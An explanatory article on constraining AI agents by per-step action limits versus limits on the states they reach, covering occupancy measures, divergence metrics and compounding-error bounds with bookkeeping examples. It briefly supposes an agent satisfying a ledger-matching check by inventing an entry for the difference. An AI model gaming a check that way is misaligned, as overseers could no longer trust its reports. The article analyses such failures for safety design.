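# Constraining where agents end up versus what they do at each step

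## What is the difference between limiting an agent's actions and limiting the states it reaches?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment to pursue a goal, such as a program that steers a car or keeps a company's accounts. Designers can limit an agent with per-step constraints or state constraints. A per-step constraint limits each action, or the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions, and designers can check it one step at a time. A state constraint limits which situations the agent may bring about, or how often. The two often rule out the same behavior, but they differ when many actions, each acceptable by itself, add up to an unacceptable situation.

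Suppose a bookkeeping agent's ledger shows a balance of $100,000, matching the bank statement. A per-step constraint might forbid any edit that changes the balance by more than 1%. Seventy edits that each add 1% would bring the balance to about $200,700, about twice the money in the bank, without breaking the limit. A state constraint would require the ledger to match the bank statement, so the first wrong edit would violate it. The per-step limit can also block correct entries. If a customer pays in $5,000, the correct entry changes the balance by 5%, so the agent would have to split it into five $1,000 entries that don't match anything on the statement.

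Seventy errors in the same direction are a worst case, but errors have also accumulated in real books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a test in which the research group Penrose Labs had language models close a software company's books, using a year of its financial data. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those of human accountants. Later they were off by more than 15%, or roughly half a million dollars. Much stronger models have since replaced those of 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but they show that accurate balances in the first month don't guarantee accurate ones later.

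### States, policies and trajectories

Researchers usually describe such problems with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has four main parts:

- a set of states, where a state s is the situation the agent is in, including everything in its environment that its actions can change (here the ledger, the bank account and any unpaid invoices);
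- a set of actions, where an action a might be a single edit;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a), a number that scores each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. If a rule depends on the past, such as "never edit a record you have not read", the designer has to include the relevant history in the state.

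A policy π is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. The horizon T is the number of steps in the run. Designers often have a base policy, a trusted or familiar one to compare the agent with, such as the habits of a careful human bookkeeper.

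A per-step constraint restricts the policy π, while a state constraint restricts the states that result from π and the environment's dynamics P together. A designer can therefore limit actions while knowing very little about the environment, but must know P or watch the agent run to work out which states will follow.

### The occupancy measure

To compare policies by where they lead, researchers use the occupancy measure: how often, on average, a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps usually discounted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on flawed reward functions, define it as

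μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the sum runs over steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, E is the average over trajectories, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values of μ add up to 1, so μ is a probability distribution. Summing μ(s, a) over the actions gives the occupancy of state s.

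Suppose the ledger matches the bank statement at steps 0 and 1 and never again, and γ is 0.9. The occupancy of "matched" is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, and the occupancy of "mismatched" is the remaining 0.81.

Expected reward is a sum over this distribution. On the same scale, the expected discounted reward of a policy is

J(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of state and action. The second equality only regroups the terms: instead of adding rewards in the order in which they arrive, it collects all the visits to one pair and multiplies their discounted frequency by that pair's reward. If a matched ledger earns 1 and a mismatched one 0, the bookkeeper's expected reward is 0.19. Runs of fixed length work the same way without discounting. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024)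 takes the probability of each pair at each step, multiplies by the reward and adds up over the steps.

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected reward, even if their individual runs look very different. This is also a weakness, because a policy that leaves every ledger wrong 1% of the time can have the same occupancy measure as one that leaves one ledger in a hundred wrong the whole time.

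### Three ways to measure closeness

"Close to the base policy" needs a number. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, review ten candidates, of which three matter here. For distributions p (the agent's) and q (the base policy's) over outcomes x:

- Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that p and q give to any one event, which equals ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.
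- KL divergence is Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ).
- Chi-squared divergence is Σ ( p(x) − q(x) )² / q(x).

In this example, the agent books each payment either to a named account or to "miscellaneous". In each row below, it uses "miscellaneous" nine percentage points more often than the base policy does.

| "Miscellaneous" under the base policy | Under the agent | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
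|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.09 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.818 |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.09 | 0.325 | 8.108 |

Total variation distance is the same in every row. From the top row to the bottom, KL divergence grows about twentyfold and chi-squared divergence about 250-fold, because chi-squared divides by the base policy's probability and so heavily penalizes actions the base policy almost never takes. Both become infinite if the agent takes an action that has zero probability under the base policy. Neither is symmetric. For example, swapping p and q in the middle row changes the KL divergence from 0.144 to 0.071.

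KL divergence is convenient because it adds up across independent choices, so ten independent bookings like those in the middle row have a joint divergence of 1.44. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) connects it to total variation distance through Pinsker's inequality, under which total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. That bound is almost exact in the top row, at 0.0902, but loose in the middle row, at 0.27.

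Any of the three can compare the agent's action probabilities with the base policy's in a given state, or compare the two occupancy measures, and the results can differ widely. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, one policy chose insulin doses much like the base policy's but tended to give slightly less, and typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Limiting the distance between action probabilities also limits the distance between the states reached, but this second limit loosens as the horizon grows.

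### Five kinds of constraint

Most limits on agents are one of five kinds, or a mixture.

| Kind | For the bookkeeper | What must be known | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Never change the balance by more than 1% in one edit | The proposed action; often facts about the current state and the history | Before the act |
| Closeness of action probabilities | In each state, choose entries with nearly the same probabilities as a trusted bookkeeper | Both policies' action probabilities in that state | Before the act, or at each step of training |
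| Forbidden states | The ledger must never differ from the bank statement | A reliable reading of the state; to check in advance, also a prediction of what the action will do | After the act; before it only with a good prediction |
| Closeness of visited states | Ledgers must be in each condition about as often as under the trusted bookkeeper | Sample trajectories from both policies, and an estimate of the distance between them | After many runs |
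| Budget over a trajectory | Correct at most $5,000 of entries in a month | The cost of each action and the total so far; for a limit on the average, many runs | Before each act for a single run; after many runs for an average |

A budget is hard to classify as a limit on either actions or states. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a limit on a run's total cost is equivalent to a check at every step, provided that the remaining budget is tracked. If the bookkeeper has used $4,200 of a $5,000 budget for corrections, another correction of $800 is allowed but one of $900 is not. The remaining $800 is therefore part of the state. The proof requires that costs are never negative, because a later refund could otherwise bring an overspent run back under its limit. Checking an action before it is taken also requires knowing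 its cost in advance.

Much of the research limits an average instead. Achiam and colleagues use a constrained Markov decision process, which caps the expected discounted total of each cost. Like expected reward, that total is a sum over the occupancy measure, so the cap restricts where the policy goes on average but not in any particular run.

### What speaks for action limits

Checks on actions take little computation, and they can work before any damage occurs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four short programs between a language-model agent and the database of a simulated airline. Before each change, a program read the proposed call and the current records, then either allowed the call or rejected it with a reason. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, the share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the experiment with new random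 seeds gave almost the same gain. Because the checks were simple, their errors were easy to count. One check was right all 161 times it fired, while another was right only 5% of the time.

Such rules are easy to trace back to their source. *NOMOS* (2026) describes how to turn a written company policy into checks on an agent's calls, with each check keeping the policy sentence it enforces. Per-step checks also help locate a fault. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles 20,000 invoice lines with purchase orders. If the final ledger is wrong, the overall result does not show whether the agent looked up the wrong terms, miscalculated, or skipped an invoice and shifted everything after it.

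An agent can also always comply with a list of prohibitions by doing nothing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, relies on this for its few absolute rules. They restrict what Claude itself does, and refusal satisfies all of them at once. Claude should therefore not undermine human oversight even to prevent someone else's attack with a biological weapon. Anthropic openly accepts this consequence for the sake of predictability, but adds in its announcement of the document that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

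Few action rules depend only on the action, though. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes rules for agents with computer-checked proofs, lists what a check may have to consult: the arguments of the call, facts from the environment, the user or resource concerned, and a record of earlier events. The more of this information a rule needs, the weaker the claim that it is easy to check.

### What speaks for state limits

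Limits on states apply to the outcome itself, so they cover bad outcomes that no forbidden action produced. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to use a secret key for its task but then fails to remove it, leaving the key exposed even though every action was permitted. They also looked for the causes of security failures in programming runs that had passed their functional tests. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of runs omitted a necessary safety step and 30.00% contained a forbidden action; some runs had both. The exact split is uncertain because another language model assigned the labels, and whether a failure counts as a wrong action or an omission depends partly on how it is described. Even so, a list of forbidden actions would have missed many of the unsafe runs.

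The airline test supports the same point. In 78% of the small model's observed failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool raised an error, so an operator would have had to check the database to find the failure, because the transcript showed no warning.

Observing the agent's state independently can be difficult. A state constraint on a bookkeeping agent works because the bank keeps its own record, which the agent cannot edit. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that trading firms check their books against their broker's records every day, whereas in the agent designs it surveys, the only record of holdings comes from the agent itself. Comparing occupancy measures is harder still. Laidlaw and colleagues can calculate the distance between action probabilities directly, but they have to train a second neural network to estimate the distance between occupancy measures.

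A state constraint also covers only what it measures. If a ledger must match the bank's records, an agent can satisfy the constraint by inventing an entry for the difference. Unlike a prohibition, a state constraint can be violated while the agent does nothing, for example when the bank deducts a fee overnight and the ledger no longer matches. Finding a mistaken payment after the bank has sent it may be too late. Preventing the payment requires predicting the state it will lead to, and even a good prediction one step ahead is enough only if the agent will still have a safe action available in the resulting state.

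## How far can the states drift when every action changes only slightly?

An agent can copy its base policy almost perfectly at every step and still end up in different states, because each action affects the agent's next state. State drift is the distance between the states an agent reaches and those it would have reached under the base policy. To work out the worst case, a designer needs only one number about the policies, e, which is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the agent's action probabilities and the base policy's. If e is 0.001, no action's probability in any state differs from the base policy's by more than 0.1 percentage points.

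### The linear bound

Both policies start in the same situation, so the drift at step 0 is zero. Suppose that after t steps it is at most t·e. Write d(s) for the probability that the agent is in state s at that point, b(s) for the same probability under the base policy, and π₀ for the base policy itself. The probabilities of being in state s and taking action a then differ by

d(s) · π(a | s) − b(s) · π₀(a | s) = [d(s) − b(s)] · π(a | s) + b(s) · [π(a | s) − π₀(a | s)]

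The first term on the right is drift from earlier steps, which contributes at most t·e to the total variation distance. The second is the new difference in actions, which contributes at most e. The environment responds the same way to a given state and action whichever policy chose the action, so its response cannot add to the difference. After t + 1 steps the drift is therefore at most (t + 1)·e, and by induction the rule holds for every t. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for language models, whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) and whose state is the text so far.

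For a bookkeeping agent with e = 0.001, the drift after 50 steps is at most 0.05, so the chance that the ledger is wrong differs from the base policy's by at most five percentage points. After 1,000 steps the limit is 1, the maximum possible total variation distance, so it no longer constrains the drift.

Costs add up faster. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, depending on the state and the action. At step t the two policies' average costs can differ by at most t·e, so over the whole run they can differ by at most

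e · (1 + 2 + … + T) = e · T(T + 1) / 2

or roughly half of e·T². Making a run ten times as long can therefore make the extra cost about a hundred times as large.

### A trap state

Drift can be that bad in environments with a trap state, which the agent cannot leave or can leave only with great difficulty. Suppose a trusted bookkeeper never deletes the only copy of the company's transaction records, while the agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting it at each step. The records survive 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%, so the agent ends up in the trap in 63.2% of runs. The table below counts every step from the deletion onward as lost.

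| Steps | Chance of ending in the trap | Linear bound on drift | Average number of lost steps | Bound on summed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 4.9 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% | 368 | 500.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | no limit | 9,001 | no limit |

As runs lengthen from 10 to 100 steps, the average loss grows 89-fold, close to the hundredfold growth of the bound. In longer runs the growth slows, because a run cannot lose more steps than it has.

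No environment can produce more drift than this trap for the same e. We can run the two policies side by side and have them share their random choices as far as possible. While both are in the same state, they then take the same action with probability at least 1 − e. After t steps they are still in the same state with probability at least (1 − e)ᵗ, so the drift is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, which is the drift in the trap. To guarantee less drift, a designer has to know something more, for example that the effects of a mistake die out.

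### Ross and Bagnell's lost learner

The best-known version of this argument comes from imitation learning, in which a learner trains on recordings of an expert and tries to choose the same actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's errors compound and that its extra cost can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the theorem. If the learner picks a wrong action with average probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

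The recordings cover only the expert's states. One wrong action can take the learner to a state that appears in none of them, where it has no information about what to do. In the worst case it is lost from then on and pays the full cost of every remaining step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, turn this into a sum. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs T − t + 1, so the average extra cost is

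T · ε + (T − 1) · ε(1 − ε) + … + 1 · ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, this comes to 368, the same figure as in the trap table. A lost learner is effectively trapped even if the environment has a way back, because it has no examples of anyone taking it.

Ross and Bagnell make weaker assumptions than the linear bound requires. Their ε measures the learner's error rate only in the expert's states, averaged over the run, so the errors may all fall at the start. For example, a learner with an average error rate of one in 100,000 over 1,000 steps could have a 1% chance of a wrong action at the first step and make no later errors in the expert's states. If it is lost for all 1,000 steps in 1% of runs, it spends an average of 10 steps per run lost, which is exactly T²ε.

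A learner can also go wrong without staying wrong. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts the next item in a sequence from the previous one. It errs at rate ε when it receives the correct previous item, but when it has to use its own predictions, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / (4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, that is about 284 mistakes instead of one. The formula applies to a case with two possible items, where each error flips all later predictions until another error flips them back.

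These examples prove that the bound is tight for a given error rate, but not that every learner must do this badly. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, a learner that copied a single recording would match the expert perfectly. They therefore constructed harder problems, showing that for any learner with N recordings there is an environment with |S| states in which its expected loss is at least of the order of |S|T²/N. This holds even if the learner can question the expert during its own runs. They designed these environments to make mistakes hard to recover from. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, Ross and colleagues' bound would grow only linearly with T for a learner with error rate ε in the states it visits itself.

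### The discounted version

Many training methods have no fixed horizon and discount later steps instead. Achiam and colleagues prove a matching bound as Lemma 3 of their paper. Let d(s) and b(s) now be the discounted occupancies of state s under the agent and the base policy, and let D be the average total variation distance between their action probabilities, taken over the states that the base policy visits. Then

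Σ |d(s) − b(s)| ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ) · D

The factor arises because a deviation at one step can affect every later step. Relative to that step, the later ones have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The 2 is there because the sum on the left is twice the total variation distance.

With γ = 0.99 the factor is 198, so the total variation distance between the distributions of visited states is at most 99 times D. If actions differ by 0.001 on average, the states can drift by up to 0.099, and once D passes about 0.0101 the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The trap comes close to this worst case too, since an agent with a 0.1% chance per step of falling in has a discounted trap occupancy of 0.090.

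Lemma 3 has a practical advantage over the linear bound because D is an average over the base policy's states rather than a maximum over all states. A designer can estimate D from recordings of the base policy before the agent has run.

But discounting also hides late drift. The trap's occupancy is only 9%, although the same agent ends a 1,000-step run in the trap 63% of the time. This is because at γ = 0.99 all the steps after the 500th together carry less than 1% of the weight. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, warn that discounting costs can therefore favor policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. Moving γ closer to 1 gives late steps more weight but loosens the bound. At γ = 0.999, the limit on drift is 999 times D. Agnihotri and colleagues replace this factor with a constant that depends on how quickly the influence of earlier states dies out. For language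 models, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, note that training usually involves no discounting, which would make the factor infinite, so they use the number of steps instead.

### A budget for the whole run

KL divergence gives a more useful link between limits on actions and limits on states. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product:

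P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

To compare the agent with the base policy, divide this product by the same product with π₀ in place of π. The starting probability and all the transition probabilities appear in both, so they cancel. Only the ratios π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) remain, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum. Averaging over the agent's trajectories gives the chain rule:

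KL(agent's trajectories, base policy's trajectories) = E[ Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ), π₀(· | sₜ)) ]

The divergence between whole trajectories is the expected sum of the per-step divergences. A designer can therefore estimate it from the agent's runs and the two policies' action probabilities, without a model of the environment.

The state at any step is one part of the trajectory, and discarding the rest cannot make the two policies easier to tell apart. By this principle, the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the policies' state distributions at any step cannot exceed the divergence between their trajectory distributions. If the per-step divergences add up to at most B, Pinsker's inequality implies that the state drift, measured in total variation distance, is at most √(B/2).

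To keep the drift at or below 0.05, B can be at most 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Spread over 1,000 steps, this averages 0.000005 nats per step. With that much divergence at a step, the agent can raise the probability of an action from 50% under the base policy to about 50.16%. If the base policy takes an action 0.01% of the time, the agent can raise that to only about 0.0133%.

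The next table shows what happens when a designer fixes the allowance at 0.000005 nats and then lets the agent run for longer.

| Steps | Limit on drift with 0.000005 nats at every step | Average per step that keeps drift within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.000005 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.0000005 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.00000005 |
| 400,000 | 1.00 (no limit) | 0.0000000125 |

A limit on the sum of deviations bounds drift over any number of steps, but a fixed limit per step does not. A better proof would not change this, because the drift can actually happen. If an agent repeatedly faces the same choice and its probabilities differ slightly from the base policy's, the share of times it picks each option will eventually be enough to tell the two policies apart. When the state includes a ledger that keeps every entry, it includes that difference too.

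The same reasoning works with total variation distance, because the induction behind the linear bound adds up the differences from each step. Keeping their sum below 0.05 over 1,000 steps requires an average below 0.00005 per step. On a fifty-fifty choice, the KL budget permits a total variation distance of 0.0016 at every step, about 30 times as much. But only the total variation budget is usable for actions the base policy never takes, such as deleting the records, because they make the KL divergence infinite.

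Under either budget, the deviation can be concentrated in a few states. Li and colleagues object to relying on averages because a large deviation in a rare state barely changes them. In their example, the agent differs from the base policy in only one situation, by 1 nat. If that situation comes up in one run in 10,000, the sum is only 0.0001 nats. Such a small sum is appropriate for measuring state drift, since the deviation changes at most one run in 10,000. But it offers little reassurance if a wrong action in that situation would be catastrophic.

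A small drift can also make rare disasters much more common. If a disaster happens once in 100,000 runs under the base policy, a total variation distance of 0.05 would by itself allow it to happen in 5% of the agent's runs. The KL budget of 0.005 nats is stricter and allows about 0.13%, which is still 130 times the original rate.

Common training methods don't keep such a budget. Proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for training language models, computes the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token the model produced, and removes the incentive for further change once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues show that this ratio is a poor measure of deviation. Raising a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.1% gives a ratio of 100 and triggers the limit, although the probability rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. Lowering another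 token from 99% to 80% is a change of 19 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.81, which is within the range. If this second change happened at ten steps in a row, the old model would pick the usual token every time in 90% of runs and the new model in only 11%.

### How loose the bounds are

In most environments these bounds are far too pessimistic. Suppose the agent shifts a fifty-fifty choice to 50.1% at each of 1,000 steps. Here e is 0.001, as in the trap example, so the linear bound allows a drift of 1. The chain rule gives a total KL divergence of 0.002 nats, which limits the drift to at most 0.032. The actual drift is about 0.025, even if the state records every choice. The linear bound is about 40 times too high in this example, compared with only 1.6 times for the trap.

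Training methods that rely on the guarantees have to take very small steps. Achiam and colleagues derived an update with guaranteed limits on reward and cost, then replaced it with an approximation because its steps would have been too small to be practical.

The problem is worse for language models, since every token is a step. Before an update, trainers estimate how much it will improve the reward by assuming that the model will keep producing the same partial texts. The error in that estimate depends at each step on the change in actions, at most e, multiplied by the drift, at most t·e. Summing over T steps gives the classical bound of 2T(T − 1)e². For a response of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, Li and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,677, although the reward can never exceed 1. Their best refinement, which also uses the divergence of the whole response,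 lowers the bound to 4.1, still more than any possible improvement. Yet the same calculation assumes a total variation distance of 0.05 between whole responses, which by itself implies that the average reward cannot change by more than 0.05. Most of the looseness therefore comes from deriving the bound from per-token maximums. Qi and colleagues give a bound that uses only the expected sum of per-token differences, which they note is tighter for long responses.

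Training can work well outside the guaranteed range. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and discarded every response that strayed too far from the model that had generated it. Training was stable with an average limit of 0.001 nats per token. For a 4,096-token response, that permits about 4.1 nats in total, roughly 800 times the budget that guarantees a drift of at most 0.05. This suggests that typical deviations do much less harm than the worst case, though stable training doesn't prove that the drift was small. Training failed when they raised the average limit to 0.002 nats, and also when they instead limited the single worst token to 0.1 nats. It worked when they applied these two looser limits together, with the worst-token limit catching large single deviations and the average limit catching the accumulation of small ones.

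There is a similar gap in imitation learning. Rajaraman and colleagues found that the argument from total variation distance greatly overstates how many recordings a learner needs when the expert acts partly at random. With one state, 100 possible actions and 10,000 recordings, the distance would be on the order of 0.1, while a direct analysis of the learner's loss gives an error term nearer 0.0001, up to constants and a logarithm. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) confirm with a three-state example that the quadratic bound is tight, but also show that the extra factor of T disappears if the learner's error is measured over whole trajectories instead of averaged per step. In their experiments, the learner's loss relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon.

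## What decides whether small deviations fade or compound?

In the trap example, an agent with a 0.1% chance per step of deleting a company's only copy of its records loses an average of 368 of its 1,000 steps. If someone can restore the records fairly quickly, the same agent loses about 10. The harm also depends on how the agent reacts to its own earlier errors, what its training measured, whether its actions are discrete or continuous, and whether its deviations are random or directed.

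### Recovery

Suppose the company keeps a backup, and at each step after a deletion there is a 10% chance that someone restores the records. An outage then lasts 10 steps on average. Over a long run, deletions and restorations have to balance, so the share of time without records is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) = 0.0099

or about 1%. The table shows the average number of lost steps.

| Steps | No recovery | 1% chance of recovery per step | 10% chance of recovery per step |
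|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 83 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 901 | 99 |

With a 10% chance of recovery at each step, a run ten times as long loses about ten times as many steps. A 1% chance makes little difference over 100 steps, because most outages continue until the run ends.

Ross and colleagues summarize recovery in a single number, u. Let Q(s, a) be the average total cost of the rest of the run if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert it imitates makes every later decision. Then

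u = max [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, π₀(s)) ]

where π₀(s) is the expert's choice, and the maximum covers all actions, all steps and all states that the learner reaches. In other words, u is the most that one wrong action can cost if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. Foster and colleagues define the same quantity in terms of reward and call it the recoverability parameter. With a 10% chance of recovery, u is about 10. In a trap it can be as large as the horizon T.

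If ε is the learner's error rate in the states it visits itself, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most u·T·ε. For the agent with a backup, that is 10 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10 steps, close to the actual 9.8. To prove the bound, Ross and colleagues compare runs in which the expert takes over one step later each time. For example, the learner makes the first 40 decisions in one run and the first 41 in the next, and the expert makes the rest. These two runs differ only in who makes decision 41. If the learner agrees with the expert, the cost stays the same, and if it disagrees, the cost rises by at most u. Adding up T such comparisons gives u·T·ε.

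The bound requires a low error rate in the learner's own states, whereas recordings of an expert show only the expert's. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the learner run and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

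After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. A bookkeeping agent trained this way would learn from an expert's corrections to ledgers that contain the agent's own mistakes. With enough data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to u·T, at least one of the policies performs worse than the expert by at most u·T·ε plus a constant, where ε is the average error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected.

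DAgger doesn't change u, though. If a deletion is permanent, it doesn't help to know what the expert would do next.

The agent also has to be able to find a way back. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that has left the road, where getting back requires knowing how the car will respond. The paper proves that if a learner knows all the transition probabilities, its worst-case loss grows with T^1.5 instead of T², where T is the number of steps. At 1,000 steps, the worst-case bound is about 32 times smaller, ignoring constants. In general, no algorithm can improve on T^1.5.

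### Feedback

Many deviations are amounts rather than single events. Let x(t) be the gap between a ledger and the bank statement in month t, and suppose that

x(t + 1) = a · x(t) + e

where e is the new error each month and a is the factor by which the old gap grows or shrinks. If monthly checks remove a tenth of the gap, a is 0.9. If nobody corrects old errors, a is 1. If the agent bases new estimates on the wrong balance, a can exceed 1. Starting from zero, the gap after t months is e · (1 − aᵗ) / (1 − a), or t·e when a is 1.

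| Months | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5e | 10e | 12.6e |
| 100 | 10e | 100e | 2,610e |
| 200 | 10e | 200e | 346,000e |

After 10 months, the largest gap is only about twice the smallest, so a short test could easily miss the difference between a system that settles down and one that gets out of control.

Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a strict version of this. For any two runs of the same system, the effect of a difference in starting states, or in actions at any step, must shrink at least as fast as C·ρᵏ after k steps, for some constant C and some ρ below 1. If the actions differ by e at every step, the total effect is then at most C·e / (1 − ρ), which gives the 10e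 in the table when C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues treat stability as the counterpart of recoverability for continuous states.

The factor a depends on the agent as well as the environment. Suppose complaints from customers and suppliers about wrong entries would by themselves shrink the gap by 10% a month, but the agent's estimates add back 15% of the gap. Then a is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05, so the agent has made a stable environment unstable.

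### What training measures

The quadratic bound from imitation learning starts from an average error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead consider a learner trained with logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. For each recorded action a in state s, the loss is ln(1/π(a | s)), which is large when the policy π gives the expert's action a low probability. The sum over a recording depends on the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so minimizing it selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely.

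Suppose the learner chooses among M candidate policies on the basis of n recordings, and the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2M/δ) / n

With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.14. The formula does not include the horizon T, so the limit is the same for 50 steps as for 50,000.

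The proof uses the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. Until their first disagreement, both visit the same states, so this chance is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. A run without disagreement matches the expert's performance, and a run with one falls short by at most R, even if the learner never recovers. Training keeps the chance of any disagreement small, so errors are unlikely to compound.

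The result depends on four assumptions:

- The expert always takes the same action in the same state. For an expert that acts partly at random, the loss generally shrinks with the square root of n rather than with n.
- One of the candidate policies is exactly the expert's.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. If it has separate parameters for each step, ln M grows in proportion to T.
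- The total reward stays within a fixed range. If every step is worth up to 1, then R = T and the loss can grow linearly.

If the third and fourth assumptions both fail, the quadratic growth returns.

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained imitators on runs of 50 to 500 steps. The expert was a small neural network in Walker2d, a simulation in which a stick figure learns to walk, and an existing game-playing network in the Atari game BeamRider. The imitators had the same architecture as their experts but new random weights, so a perfect copy was possible. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every run length. As runs got longer, the imitators' loss stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

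The loss grew with the horizon in two other tasks. A small language model that had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order had a higher loss on longer sequences, and the loss in a simple driving game rose slightly. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the tasks, which required a more complex policy at longer horizons. A rough measure of the experts' complexity, based on the size of their networks' weights, rose sharply for the brackets and only a little for the driving game.

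The second assumption may be the hardest to satisfy outside the laboratory, since a model can rarely reproduce a human expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when it can't, training with logarithmic loss can give worse results as the horizon grows. Foster and colleagues can still rule this out, but only under the demanding condition that some candidate policy is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence over whole trajectories.

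Under the paper's assumptions, questioning the expert does not improve the guarantee in general, even if every mistake is easy to correct. It can still help in particular cases. In one example, the expert's first action is too complicated to copy from a reasonable number of recordings, but the second is simple. DAgger can leave the first action uncopied and learn to correct for the resulting error at the second.

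### Continuous actions

A language model picks each token from a fixed list, so it can match an expert's choice exactly. A robot has to choose amounts, such as the force at a joint, so it will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially, even if the environment is stable both by itself and under the expert's control.

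The theorem covers learners that receive only recordings of the expert and do not know the environment's dynamics. The learned policy must also be simple, meaning that it has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise is the same in every state. In the worst case, the cost of such a policy is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the smallest achievable error in the expert's states, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. For T = 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130.

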